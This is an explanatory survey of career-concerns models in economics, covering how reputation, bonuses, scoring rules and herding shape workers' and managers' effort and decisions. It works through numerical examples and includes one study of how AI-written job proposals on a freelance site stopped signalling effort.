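For example, suppose quality θ is spread evenly between 1 and 3, effort e reduces the applicant's payoff by e/θ, and approval is worth 1 to the applicant and θ − 2.2 to the principal. Only the best 40 per cent of applicants are then worth approving. With almost no noise, the 72 per cent with quality above about 1.56 prepare and pass. The principal gains about 0.06 per applicant, compared with 0.16 if she could approve only the best 40 per cent.

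She could do so by demanding an effort of 2.2, which only applicants of at least that quality would find worthwhile. But a result just below 2.2 would then almost certainly come from a good applicant with slightly bad luck, so she would want to approve it. Applicants foresee this, so the standard falls. Si and Zhou show that if she can commit to a standard in advance, more precision always helps her.

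They trace the problem to the yes-or-no decision. If the applicant's reward instead rises linearly with his reputation, greater precision still makes him work harder to impress the principal, but it never harms her.

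## How does effort change over a career, and what can pay contracts do about it?

In a career of more than two years, a good result early on raises a worker's pay in every later year, because employers use it in each new forecast of her ability. But over time, employers become surer of her ability and react less to each new result, and she has fewer years left to benefit. Holmstrom worked out how much effort these incentives produce in each year.

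### Four years with fixed ability

Suppose a career lasts four years, ability never changes, and the variances of ability and of each year's noise are both 1. The worker values future pay as much as present pay. Before each year, employers' forecast of her ability is then a simple average of the prior mean and all her results so far, with the effort they expected subtracted from each result. Her first result makes up half of the forecast for the second year, a third for the third and a quarter for the fourth.

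| Year | Effect of one more unit of output on later pay | Return to effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1/3 + 1/4 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 4 | none | 0 |

A unit of effort adds one unit of output in every year, so the efficient return is 1. The worker works slightly too hard in her first year and too little in the others. If effort a costs a²/2, her effort each year equals that year's return, and output minus the cost of effort totals 1.13 over the four years, compared with 2 under efficient effort.

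The decline comes partly from approaching retirement and partly from what employers have already learned about her ability. In the third year she has one year of pay left to influence, like the worker in the two-period model, but her return is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because employers have already seen two results. With fixed ability and any discounting of future pay, effort would eventually fall towards zero even if she never retired.

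Overwork lasts longer in a longer career. In a forty-year career without discounting, the return starts at 3.28 and stays above 1 for the first fourteen years. If she never retires but values each year's pay at 0.9 of the previous year's, the return starts at 1.56 and drops below 1 in the fourth year.

None of these numbers depends on how well she has done, so workers of the same age have the same incentive to work whatever their past performance. Average wages in the model fall with age because employers pay for the effort they expect, and they expect less each year. In practice, wages usually rise with experience, but the model doesn't include workers getting better at their jobs.

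Holmstrom cites a study by Medoff and Abraham that measured the productivity of different age groups within job categories. It found some, though not overwhelming, evidence that younger people produced more. If employers place equally able people in the same jobs, the young must be working harder. But that assumption is very uncertain, because the older people in a junior job may be the ones their employer decided not to promote.

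### Ability that keeps changing

Reputation loses its force in this model because employers eventually learn everything there is to know. Holmstrom therefore lets ability change by a random amount each year, as when new technology makes some skills obsolete. In the long run, what employers learn from each result exactly offsets the uncertainty that the latest change in ability has added. Their forecast then follows a fixed rule:

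new forecast = μ* × old forecast + (1 − μ*) × (Y − a*)

Here μ* is the weight on the old forecast and has nothing to do with the average ability μ. Let β now stand for the discount factor, the value today of one unit of pay next year, instead of the weight on reputation. One more unit of output this year raises next year's forecast by 1 − μ*, the following year's by μ*(1 − μ*), and so on. Discounting these gains and adding them up gives

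return to effort = β(1 − μ*) + β²μ*(1 − μ*) + β³μ*²(1 − μ*) + … = β(1 − μ*) / (1 − βμ*)

The weight μ* depends only on r, the variance of the yearly change in ability divided by the variance of the noise:

μ* = 1 + r/2 − √(r + r²/4)

| r | μ* | Return at β = 0.5 | Return at β = 0.9 | Return at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

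When yearly changes in ability have the same variance as luck, employers rely mostly on the latest result, so the worker gets her reward quickly. When the changes have a hundredth of that variance, employers revise their forecast slowly. She gets the same total reward, but most of it arrives years later, and discounting at β = 0.9 removes more than half of its value.

In the bottom row with β = 0.9, a newcomer's return starts above its long-run level of 0.46 if employers begin with a variance of 1 for her ability, the same as that of the noise. Her return is 1.45 in the first year, 1.14 in the second, 0.95 in the third and 0.55 by the tenth. Holmstrom proves that effort always moves steadily towards its long-run level, from above if employers start out knowing less about ability than they will in the long run, and from below if they start out knowing more. He regards the first case as the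 normal one.

### What remains of Fama's claim

Fama argued that the labour market could make a manager bear the full cost of his own slacking. This holds in Holmstrom's model if the manager does not discount the future (β = 1) and his ability keeps changing, because the formula then gives a return of exactly 1, however small the changes. His career must also be long enough for employers' learning to have settled down and for each result to have its full effect on pay. He must be indifferent to risk, and output must rise in a straight line with both ability and effort.

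As the table shows, discounting weakens Fama's claim most visibly. At β = 0.99 the claim is still a good approximation in every row, but at β = 0.9 its accuracy depends heavily on how fast ability changes. The claim is therefore weakest when ability is stable and luck matters a lot, because wages are then slowest to reward effort.

Even if the return is 1, a risk-averse manager bears risk that his firm could bear more easily. Holmstrom calls this the most obvious reason to write contracts. A guaranteed wage would protect the manager but also remove his reason to work.

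The return can also be too high, if the market pays more for extra ability than that ability produces in the present job. In the earlier example, the engineer's ability averages 60 thousand dollars and her forecast rises by a fifth of any increase in output. Suppose there is also a senior job in which a person of ability θ produces 3θ − 120, compared with θ in the ordinary job. The two jobs are equally productive at 60, so employers promote her if her forecast ends up above that, which happens half the time. An increase in her forecast raises her pay three times as much above 60 as below it, and on average twice as much as it would without the senior job. Her incentive therefore doubles from 1/5 to 2/5, although a unit of effort still adds only one unit to her present output. If the incentive was already efficient, this kind of promotion ladder would cause overwork.

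Holmstrom concludes that efficiency requires "quite restrictive conditions". He expects explicit incentives to be least needed at the start of a career and where returns to ability are convex, so that each extra unit of ability is worth more than the last.

### Effort that builds skill

Whether workers put in too much effort early in their careers also depends on how effort affects output. *Career Concerns and the Nature of Skills* (Cisternas, 2018) shows that early effort can be too high if it adds directly to output and doesn't affect the worker's skills. If output depends only on skill, and skill comes from past effort, the worker always invests too little.

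The four-year career shows how the two cases can differ. Suppose a worker's extra unit of effort in the first year adds nothing to output that year but permanently raises her skill. Her output is then one unit higher in each of the next three years, or 3 units in all. Employers do not know about the extra skill, so her second-year wage is unchanged. Her better second-year result raises her third-year wage by 1/3, and her second- and third-year results together raise her fourth-year wage by 1/2. She receives 0.83 of the 3 units, whereas in the original model she received 1.08 for adding a single unit.

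Employers would make opposite mistakes in the two cases. When effort adds directly to output, they mistake temporary effort for lasting ability and may overpay the worker for years. They mistake lasting ability for luck when effort builds skill, so they raise her pay only gradually. Because their forecast never rises by more than her skill has, she can't recover the full value of her investment. Cisternas also attributes the difference to two kinds of error in interpreting output.

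Employers make neither error in equilibrium, but the worker's choice still depends on both errors. For this reason, Cisternas told the American Economic Association, wages "may not be truly reflecting the returns to investing in ability." The problem matters most for learning that an employer can't see. A degree or certificate would let the worker prove her investment and collect the reward sooner.

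### Waiting for a breakthrough

Research, acting and some legal careers do not produce steady results. A chemist may work for years before a discovery establishes her reputation. Bonatti and Hörner's breakthrough model describes such careers. In the model, only a skilled worker can succeed, and nobody knows at the outset whether she is skilled.

Each week without a breakthrough slightly lowers the probability that a worker is skilled. If half of all workers are skilled, and only they have breakthroughs, at a rate of one a year, this probability falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one year without success and to 0.05 after three. It falls faster if she works harder, because failure despite more effort is stronger evidence that she is unskilled. Until she has a breakthrough, competing employers pay her what they expect her to produce, given this probability and the effort they expect. Afterwards she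 earns the wage of a worker known to be skilled.

The worker's reason to work is the difference between the wage she would earn after a breakthrough and the wage she earns without one. A generous wage before a breakthrough therefore weakens her effort, whereas in Holmstrom's model the level of pay has no effect on effort. At the start, employers are hopeful and pay well, so a breakthrough would raise her pay only a little. As they lose hope, her wage falls and she works harder because success becomes more valuable. Later she too loses hope and gives up. Effort before a breakthrough therefore has a single peak, which may come in the middle of a career, while workers in Holmstrom's model work hardest at the start.

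Bonatti and Hörner show that the worker does "too little, too late" compared with what would be best for society, whatever wages employers pay her while she has yet to make a breakthrough. At the end of her career she makes no effort, because she has no time left to benefit from a reputation. Her effort would still benefit society on balance, because a breakthrough on the last day is worth as much as one on the first. Even if her total effort stayed the same, society would be better off if she made more of it early.

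An up-or-out rule, such as a law firm's practice of dismissing associates who do not make partner by a deadline, penalizes failure. A large enough penalty can make a worker's effort rise all the way to the deadline. Bonatti and Hörner find cases in which the penalty makes her better off, because employers who expect her to work harder also pay her more.

Under certain assumptions about the cost of effort, wages before a breakthrough also rise and then fall. Bonatti and Hörner compare this pattern with the 1969 to 1988 records of managers at a medium-sized American service firm, which Baker, Gibbs and Holmstrom analysed. Among junior managers who had gone eight years without promotion, real wages first rose and then declined, as in the model. But managers who were promoted had usually received raises beforehand, so their employer was learning from more than a single decisive event. Bonatti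 and Hörner acknowledge that growing skill combined with ordinary learning about ability could produce the same pattern.

### Bonuses that grow as retirement approaches

If reputation motivates the young more than the old, employers can adjust bonuses to make up the difference. Gibbons and Murphy (1991), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns*, argue that the best contract sets the bonus so that it and reputation together provide the right total incentive. The bonus should therefore be largest just before retirement.

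A two-year version shows the calculation. Each year competing employers offer a one-year contract with a fixed part and a share of that year's output, b₁ in the first year and b₂ in the second. Because they compete, expected pay equals expected output, so the fixed part in the second year is (1 − b₂) times the output they expect. Only this part rises with their forecast. The rest depends on what the worker really produces. If s is the slope of the forecast, then

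total incentive in year 1 = b₁ + (1 − b₂) × s

total incentive in year 2 = b₂

A worker who didn't mind risk should get the whole of her output in both years. Her effort would be efficient, and her reputation would be worth nothing to her, because pay would depend entirely on results. Suppose instead that risk costs her ρ/2 times the variance of her total pay, and that effort a costs a²/2. In the second year, the best compromise between effort and risk is

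b₂ = 1 / (1 + ρ × V)

where V is the variance of second-year output once employers have seen the first result. In the first year the best total incentive is

B₁ = (1 − ρ × b₂ × σ_θ²) / (1 + ρ × (σ_θ² + σ_ε²))

and the bonus is what remains after subtracting the career incentive:

b₁ = B₁ − (1 − b₂) × s

With both variances equal to 1 and ρ = 0.5, V is 1.5 and s is 1/2. The second-year bonus is then 57 per cent of output. The best total incentive in the first year is 0.36, and 0.21 of that comes from reputation, so the first-year bonus is only 14 per cent of output.

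The early bonus is small partly because of reputation. The total incentive is also lower in the first year, since ability is more uncertain then and affects pay in both years. A worker who turns out to be less able than she hoped loses part of her bonus in both years, and a smaller first bonus partly insures her against this. If she dislikes risk much more, with ρ = 2, the career incentive alone is 0.375, but the best total is only 0.1. The first-year bonus should then be negative, so that a good result lowers her pay that year.

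Gibbons and Murphy tested the prediction that bonuses should be stronger near retirement, using data on chief executives' pay and their companies' stock-market performance, and found support for it. Chief executives suit the test because their pay and their firms' share prices are public. The evidence fits career concerns, but it also fits another explanation. An employer can spread the reward for this year's work over the executive's remaining years, so it needs to pay more of the reward at once when few years remain. That would strengthen bonuses near retirement even if everyone already knew the executive's ability.

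### Pay that outsiders can read

A bonus can also reveal a worker's results to other employers. In *Aligning Ambition and Incentives* (Koch and Peyrache, 2008), outsiders can't see output, but they know the contract, and workers can show them what they earned. If every level of output leads to a different payment, outsiders can infer output from pay. The employer's choice of pay scheme therefore also determines how much outsiders learn about a worker's output.

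In one model, a worker knows whether he is talented or ordinary and must make an effort to have any chance of high output. Talented and ordinary workers produce different amounts whether they succeed or fail, so exact output always reveals which kind he is. If his reputation is based on exact output, it therefore gives him no reason to make an effort.

For example, suppose an employer has one talented worker and one ordinary worker. Effort costs each of them 10 and succeeds with probability 0.8 for the talented worker and 0.4 for the ordinary one. Next year the market will pay 40 more to a worker known to be talented than to one known to be ordinary. If pay reveals output, bonuses must cover the whole cost of effort, so the employer pays the two workers an average of 20 in total. If she instead pays the same bonus for either worker's success and nothing for failure, outsiders put the probability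 of talent at 2/3 after a bonus and 1/4 without one. Success then raises a worker's expected future wage by 16.7. A bonus of 8.3 is now enough to make even the ordinary worker try, and the employer pays an average of only 10 in total.

The ambiguous scheme gives the talented worker more incentive than he needs. Motivating the two workers costs 30 in bonuses and future wages combined, instead of 20. The employer doesn't mind, because other firms pay for the reputation. Koch and Peyrache prove that the best contract in their model always leaves some doubt about ability, even when reputation is worth less than in this example. They also find that an employer may prefer to hide output and let workers compete for a fixed pool of bonuses, so that outsiders learn only who won.

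### When a worker gains from being underrated

Gibbons and Murphy's contracts last one year, and the market sets new terms after each result. Prat and Jovanovic (2014), in *Dynamic contracts when the agent's quality is unknown*, instead let a firm and a risk-averse worker commit for as long as they like. Because the worker can't leave for a better offer, the firm no longer has to pay for ability and designs pay to reward effort.

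This gives the worker a reason to look less able than she is. If she secretly slacks, the firm attributes part of the poor result to low ability and expects less of her from then on. When she returns to normal effort, her results beat these lower expectations, and the firm attributes some of the difference to hard work and rewards her for it.

In the four-year career with fixed ability, suppose the firm pays a bonus each year on output above its forecast, at rates b₁ to b₄. A worker who produces one unit less in the first year loses b₁ that year. But this lowers the firm's forecasts for the next three years by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which raises her later bonuses by b₂/2 + b₃/3 + b₄/4 in total. The same fractions that encourage effort in Holmstrom's model therefore discourage it here.

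To leave her with a net incentive of 0.5 in every year, the firm needs these bonus rates:

| Year | Bonus rate on output above the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.50 |

High bonus rates make the worker's pay depend more on luck, and the firm has to compensate her for this risk. In Prat and Jovanovic's model, this can be so expensive at the start that the firm prefers to pay a safe wage and ask for no effort until it knows her better. Under the preferences they assume, the effort it asks for then jumps from zero to its full level. When the market instead resets wages each period, effort can do nearly the opposite, starting high and falling to zero once employers know the worker well.

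Better early information about ability therefore makes the parties better off under a long-term contract but worse off when wages follow the market, as Prat and Jovanovic (2010) show in *Dynamic Incentive Contracts Under Parameter Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the work. Long-term commitment also implies that bonuses should depend less on results as a worker gains experience, whereas Gibbons and Murphy's theory implies that they should depend more. Gibbons and Murphy's findings on chief executives fit the theory of short-term contracts better, at least for people whom other companies can readily hire.

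Most workers can leave, and those with the best results are the most likely to receive outside offers. Full commitment is more believable when the firm is learning only how well the worker suits this particular job. Outside employers would then have no reason to pay for that fit, and the best contract would be the same.

### Firms that commit when workers can leave

Bonatti and Hörner study an intermediate case in which firms can promise future wages but workers can quit at any time. A worker who has a breakthrough moves to another job, so the firm can pay her only until then. Any promise of future wages therefore weakens her incentive to succeed. Paying her in advance would avoid this, because she would keep the money whether or not she succeeded, but she could take it and leave.

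The next best solution is to pay as late as possible. A promise to pay an unsuccessful worker discourages effort only if she is skilled, since an unskilled worker would fail however hard she tried. With the earlier numbers, 27 per cent of workers who have failed for a year are skilled, compared with only 5 per cent of those who have failed for three years. For the same expected cost to the firm, the later payment therefore discourages effort less than a fifth as much.

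When the cost of effort rises linearly, the best contract pays a constant wage while the worker works as hard as possible, and a lump sum at the end if she still hasn't succeeded. If the contract is long, a period of no pay and no effort comes before the lump sum. Workers in this model are indifferent to risk, so the steady wage and severance pay don't come from risk aversion, which is how economists usually explain them.

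### A bonus that works whatever the market expects

All these contracts are designed on the assumption that the market's expectations about effort are fixed. But when effort makes results more informative about ability, more than one expectation can be self-fulfilling. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* looks for the cheapest bonuses that make the worker exert effort in every equilibrium.

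In the earlier example of a project that succeeds or fails, effort raised the chance of success by 0.4 on average, and success was worth 0.48 in reputation if employers expected effort and nothing if they expected none. If effort now costs 0.3, reputation alone can't motivate the worker, because success has to be worth at least 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, to her. A bonus of about 0.27 makes up the difference if employers expect her to work, but she needs a bonus of the full 0.75 if they expect her to shirk.

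An employer who offers everyone a bonus of 0.27 risks getting no effort, while offering everyone 0.75 is safe but expensive. She can secure everyone's effort for less by offering identical workers different bonuses. Suppose half of them get slightly more than 0.75. They will work regardless of what anyone expects. Outside employers know this, so they expect at least half of the workforce to try, which makes success worth at least 0.2 in reputation to every worker. The other half will therefore work for slightly more than 0.55.

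The employer can apply the same reasoning to smaller groups. Each group's effort makes success more impressive, so the next group needs a smaller bonus. In the cheapest scheme, bonuses range continuously from 0.75 down to 0.27 and average about 0.54, so the employer saves more than a quarter compared with giving everyone the safe bonus.

The scheme works only if outsiders know how bonuses vary within the firm but not what each worker gets. If they knew each worker's bonus, they would expect little effort from the badly paid ones, and the employer would have to pay everyone 0.75. Pay secrecy can therefore increase inequality among identical workers in this model. The paper also predicts greater inequality where future pay depends more on reputation.

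Firms rarely assign bonuses by lottery, but the paper suggests that individual bargaining and hiring managers' discretion could have the same effect, provided the resulting pay differences are unrelated to ability. These practices would produce unequal pay anyway, so the inequality alone doesn't show that employers are using it to protect themselves against pessimistic expectations. A better test would be whether pay among similar workers becomes more equal when outsiders can see individual contracts.

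## When does the wish to look able harm the principal?

A worker's wish to look able can harm her employers even when they get the right amount of effort from her. It can make their forecasts less accurate, and it can lead her to favour tasks that make her look good and avoid decisions that would reveal how able she is.

### Agents who differ in how well they can inflate results

In the basic model, effort leaves the forecast accurate only because employers know how strongly the agent responds to incentives, and so how much to subtract from her result. When effort a costs a²/(2γ), she chooses effort γb, where b is the slope of the forecast. Suppose γ varies between agents and employers can't see it. Frankel and Kartik (2019) call this trait gaming ability in *Muddled Information*. Some students, for example, have tutors who drill them for a test, and some website owners are better than others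 at getting a page to the top of the search results. Employers can still subtract average effort, but a good result may now come from an able agent who did little to improve it or from a less able one who did a great deal.

Suppose ability and γ are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the outcome contains no other noise. Effort then has a variance of b² across agents, so the employers' best slope satisfies

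b = 1 / (1 + b²)

This gives a slope of about 0.68, and the average squared error of the forecast is 0.32. If every agent had the same γ, however large, the error would be zero. If a good forecast becomes twice as valuable to agents, they all respond twice as strongly to any given slope. Employers then lower the slope to 0.5, but the error still rises to 0.50.

Frankel and Kartik find more generally that stronger incentives make actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about what agents would have done without the incentive. New users of the data can therefore harm existing ones. If landlords start checking credit scores, borrowers have more reason to game them, and the scores become less useful to banks.

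### Promising to respond less

A slope of 0.68 is the employers' best response to agents' behavior, which itself depends on the slope. In a companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik ask what slope a principal would choose if she could announce it in advance and keep to it. With the same numbers, the possible rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Slope | Average squared error |
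|---|---|---|
| Ignore the outcome | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract average effort and trust the rest | 1 | 1 |
| Best response to what agents do | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best slope announced in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Lowering the slope slightly below 0.68 barely harms the principal, because 0.68 already makes the best use of the data and small departures from the best choice have little effect. The lower slope also gives agents less reason to inflate their results, which makes the data more accurate. The slope that best balances these two effects is 0.59.

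The promise is hard to keep because, once agents have responded to a slope of 0.59, their results are accurate enough to justify a slope of 0.74, and the principal would like to use it. If agents expect her to switch, they go back to inflating their results.

A bank or college with many rivals would find Frankel and Kartik's advice harder to follow, because it would lose out to competitors who used the data fully. They suggest that more competition between colleges may therefore make admissions less accurate. Their advice better suits a dominant search engine or a government that can regulate a whole market.

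The advice can also reverse if the principal wants to predict gaming ability, as a college might if skill at preparing for a test helps students later. In this example, she should commit to responding more strongly than she would after the fact once gaming ability has a weight of more than about 0.38 in what she wants to predict. The same may be true if she profits from effort. Lowering the slope from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces average effort by 14 per cent, which is a gain if the effort goes into gaming but a loss if it goes into useful work.

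### Scores that hide their parts

A principal who can't commit to responding less may get some of the same benefit from having less information. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies an intermediary that combines several measures into one score, as FICO does for borrowers. A borrower can improve her score without becoming more likely to repay by spreading her spending across several cards, which lowers the share of the credit limit she uses on each.

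Suppose employers judge programmers by a supervised test and a portfolio. Ability has a variance of 1. Nobody can game the test, but luck adds a variance of 1 to the result. The portfolio would reveal ability exactly if nobody polished it, but programmers differ in their skill at polishing, γ, which has a standard deviation of 2.

| What employers do | Weight on test | Weight on portfolio | Average squared error |
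|---|---|---|---|
| See both measures | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.291 |
| See only the best score | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.276 |
| Commit in advance to a rule | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.271 |

The best score puts less weight on the portfolio, so programmers polish it less. It puts more weight on the test, so that the score is still right on average. If employers saw the two measures separately, they would now give them weights of 0.25 and 0.49. But they see only the total, so the best they can do is use it as their forecast.

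In this case, the score achieves about three quarters of what full commitment would, but the gain is only 5 per cent. With a single measure, the gain would be zero, because employers could work out the measure from the score. Ball considers only scores that are weighted sums and assumes that people's skill at distorting a measure is unrelated to the quality the score is meant to predict.

Hörner and Lambert's ratings also combine measures so that employers can't separate them, but the aim is to make agents work harder, whereas Ball's rater wants agents to stop wasting effort on appearances.

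### When a good application costs nothing to write

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened when one way of impressing employers began to take almost no effort. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. They used a large language model to judge how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

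Before such AI systems came into wide use, tailoring a proposal by one more standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Most prices in the sample were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

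Galdin and Silbert explain this with a model like Spence's, in which workers know their own ability and more able workers find it easier to write good proposals. AI removed that difference. The basic career-concerns model would predict no such loss, because if effort became equally easy for everyone, employers would subtract more for effort when judging ability.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any informative proposals. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Employers gained by less than 1 per cent, because workers had to compete on price and the resulting 5 per cent fall in wages outweighed the loss of abler workers. Workers' total gains from the market fell by 4 per cent.

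### Too many missions

When a job has several tasks, the wish to look able also affects how an agent divides her effort. *The economics of career concerns, part II* applies this idea to government agencies and finds that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives.

A simple normal model shows why. Suppose an official's ability θ affects every task equally, so that the result of task i is θ + aᵢ + εᵢ. All variances are 1, and the burden on her depends only on her total effort. If outsiders see the results of n tasks, a one-unit increase in any one result raises their forecast of her ability by 1/(n + 1). The return to effort is therefore 1/2 with one task, 1/3 with two and 1/6 with five. Outsiders learn more about her ability from five results than from one, but each result affects their forecast less. A second mission therefore lowers the return to effort on the first, as the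 test score did in the earlier example.

Effort can also go to the wrong task. Suppose the noise variance is 1/2 for a hospital doctor's patient numbers and 4 for the visible quality of her care. The forecast of her ability rises by 0.62 for each unit of patient numbers and by 0.08 for each unit of quality. If she minds only how much she works in total, she puts all her effort into seeing more patients, even if the hospital values both tasks equally.

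Part II finds that multiple missions do more damage when they are vague, meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing. Take the earlier project, in which effort raised the chance of success most for able workers. Suppose an agency could pursue either of two such projects, and its minister privately tells it which one to choose. If outsiders know the choice, effort is worth 0.19 to the agency's officials, as before. If outsiders think either project equally likely, a success may have come by luck on the project that nobody worked on. A success then raises their estimate of the agency's ability by only 0.30 on average, instead of 0.48, and effort is worth 0.12. Officials who find effort worthwhile only if it gains them at least 0.15 would therefore have a reason to work under a clear mission but not under a vague one.

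Part II concludes that agencies with several missions get less autonomy, and that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, applies this work to central banks that take on climate goals and competition authorities that take on social ones, and warns that these agencies may become less accountable. This argument is about incentives, and a government could still decide that the extra goal is worth the risk.

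### Restoring the balance with pay and job design

If an employer can measure one of the tasks well enough to pay for it, she can use that bonus to influence effort on the others. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, give the example of a physician who can treat more patients or spend longer with each. The hospital can pay for the number of patients treated but can't write a contract on quality. Other hospitals hear about quality through professional networks, so it affects the physician's career.

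Let a be effort on patient numbers and q effort on quality. The cost of effort is

a²/2 + q²/2 + k × a × q

where a larger k means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. Suppose a unit of either effort is worth 1 to the hospital. As long as some effort on both tasks is worthwhile, the best total incentive for patient numbers, including the bonus and any career incentive, is then

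1 + k × (career incentive for quality − 1)

If k is 0.5 and the career incentive for quality is 0.6, the best total incentive for patient numbers is 0.8. If career concerns already provide 0.2 of that, the bonus should be 0.6. A bonus of 0.8 would raise the total to 1, the full value of patient numbers to the hospital, but it would draw too much effort away from quality. With the lower bonus, effort on quality is 0.27 instead of 0.13, and effort on patient numbers is 0.67 instead of 0.93. The efficient level is 0.67 for each task, so quality is still too low, although the hospital is better off than it would be with no bonus.

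The career incentive for quality can also be too strong. If it is 1.6, the best total incentive for patient numbers is 1.3 and the bonus is 1.1. In the physician's last year, when she has no career incentives, the bonus should be 1. In this case, bonuses should be larger early in a career than at the end, which reverses Gibbons and Murphy's prediction. They assumed that one measure captures everything the employer values, so a bonus never had to correct the balance between tasks.

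In Part II, the best policy can be to pay no bonus and run an agency on a fixed budget, because any bonus would draw all the effort to the task that earns it. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that this requires strong assumptions: the employer cares only about total effort, the tasks are perfect substitutes for the agent, and all tasks bring equal career incentives.

An employer can also change who does what. Suppose a hospital has two physicians, and quality is now worth 1.2 per unit of effort. If the hospital could pay for both tasks directly, each physician should do both, because in this model dividing effort between two tasks is less tiring than putting the same amount into one. But a physician who does both builds a reputation partly on her patient numbers, so outsiders pay less attention to the quality of her work. If a specialist in quality has a career incentive of 1.2 and sharing the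 tasks cuts the incentive for quality to 0.45, specialisation produces a net gain of 1.22 and sharing produces 1.09. Sharing is better if the incentive stays above about 0.54.

### Avoiding a test of one's talent

A manager's reputation often depends more on his decisions than on how hard he works. Holmstrom considers a manager who looks for investments. Suppose he is talented with probability 0.5, and neither he nor the firm knows more than that. A project succeeds with probability 0.8 if he is talented and 0.4 if he isn't, so its overall chance is 0.6. Bayes' rule gives

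after a success: 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.67

after a failure: 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.25

The average forecast is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as the initial forecast. If the manager's wage is proportional to the forecast, investing leaves his expected wage unchanged but makes it risky. A manager who dislikes risk will prefer not to invest. Only he can see which projects are available, so he can say that he found nothing worthwhile.

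The firm may lose a great deal from this. If success would earn it $100,000 and failure would cost it $50,000, the project is worth $40,000 on average. These amounts don't affect the manager's reputation, so he ignores them. He would prefer a project that succeeded with probability 0.62 under a talented manager and 0.58 under any other, because its result would reveal very little about him.

A guaranteed wage would solve the problem if managers couldn't leave, but other firms would bid for those who proved able. Holmstrom suggests that stock options might work better than shares, because they reward success without adding to the manager's losses from failure. He leaves the question of the best contract for later work.

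In Holmstrom's second example, even a manager who doesn't mind risk stops investing. A project gains or loses 1. The manager succeeds half the time if he lacks talent and with probability s if he has it, where s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He sees s but can't prove it to anyone. The firm wants him to invest whenever s is above 0.5.

Suppose employers expect him to follow that rule. When he invests, they assume an average s of 0.75, and their forecast rises to 0.6 after a success and falls to 0.33 after a failure. If s is only slightly above 0.5, he expects investing to lower their forecast from 0.5 to about 0.47 on average. He gains from investing only if s is above the average employers assume, so he waits for an s above 0.75. Employers who realise this assume an average of 0.875 and judge failure more harshly. He then waits for an s above 0.875, and so on until he never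 invests. Holmstrom compares this to Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers who can't judge quality offer too little for the good cars and so drive them off the market.

Holmstrom also explains why the problem may be milder in practice. If pay rises more and more steeply with talent, managers have a reason to gamble on their reputations. A manager who knows that employers underrate him may take risks to show his ability. And if talented managers usually find better projects, investing is itself a sign of talent.

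A firm can also pay managers based on how their investments turn out. Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, find that such pay only partly solves the problem. In their model, a good manager always knows whether a project will succeed, and a bad one never does. Projects are profitable on average, so a bad manager should always invest. But if only good managers turn projects down, a bad one can pass for a good one by turning some down too.

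Caruana and Celentani find that managers with middling reputations invest too little early in their careers, those with poor reputations invest too much, and those with high reputations invest efficiently. Firms may have to pay managers generously after bad results, because managers may otherwise refuse worthwhile risks that could damage their future. A binding long-term contract signed before managers learned anything about themselves would remove the distortion.

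### Following the crowd

When several managers face similar decisions, employers can compare them. Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that a manager may then copy another's decision even when his own information points the other way. They assumed that able managers tend to receive the same information because they all see something real, while the others see unrelated noise.

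Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers all receive the same signal about a project, and this signal is right 80 per cent of the time. Other managers receive independent signals that are right half the time. No manager knows whether he is able, and the project is equally likely to succeed or fail. If two managers each follow their own signal, employers put the following probabilities on the second one being able.

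| Result | Probability that the second manager is able |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.65 |
| Second right, first wrong | 0.53 |
| Both wrong | 0.46 |
| Second wrong, first right | 0.13 |

Being wrong alone is much worse than being wrong in company, because two able managers never disagree in this example.

Now suppose a success earns a firm 1 million dollars and a failure costs it 1.5 million. The first manager has a favourable signal and invests, but the second has an unfavourable one. The two signals cancel out, so a similar investment by the second manager's firm has an even chance of success and would lose 0.25 million on average. He should decline, but his expected reputation is 0.56 if he invests and 0.33 if he declines, so he invests. Employers who understand this learn nothing about him from his choice, and his information goes unused.

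The copying in this example depends on able managers making the same errors. If their signals were independent, employers would judge the second manager only by whether he was right, and he would have no reason to copy. But herding does not always require such correlation, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment correcting Scharfstein and Stein's claim that it did. If the project had a 60 per cent chance of success from the start, copying the first manager would make the second more likely to be right, and would raise his expected reputation from 0.42 to 0.48 even with independent signals. Copying would hurt his firm whenever a failure cost it more than one and a half times what a success earned.

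Managers who know something about their own ability may go against the crowd instead of herding. Avery and Chevalier (1999) argued in *Herding over the Career* that managers herd when young but may later go against the crowd to show that they have become confident in their judgement. Prendergast and Stole (1996), as summarised by Caruana and Celentani, concluded nearly the reverse, that managers exaggerate early in their careers and become conservative later. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on what managers know about themselves, and theory alone can't settle which case is more common.

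### Seeing what agents do instead of how it turns out

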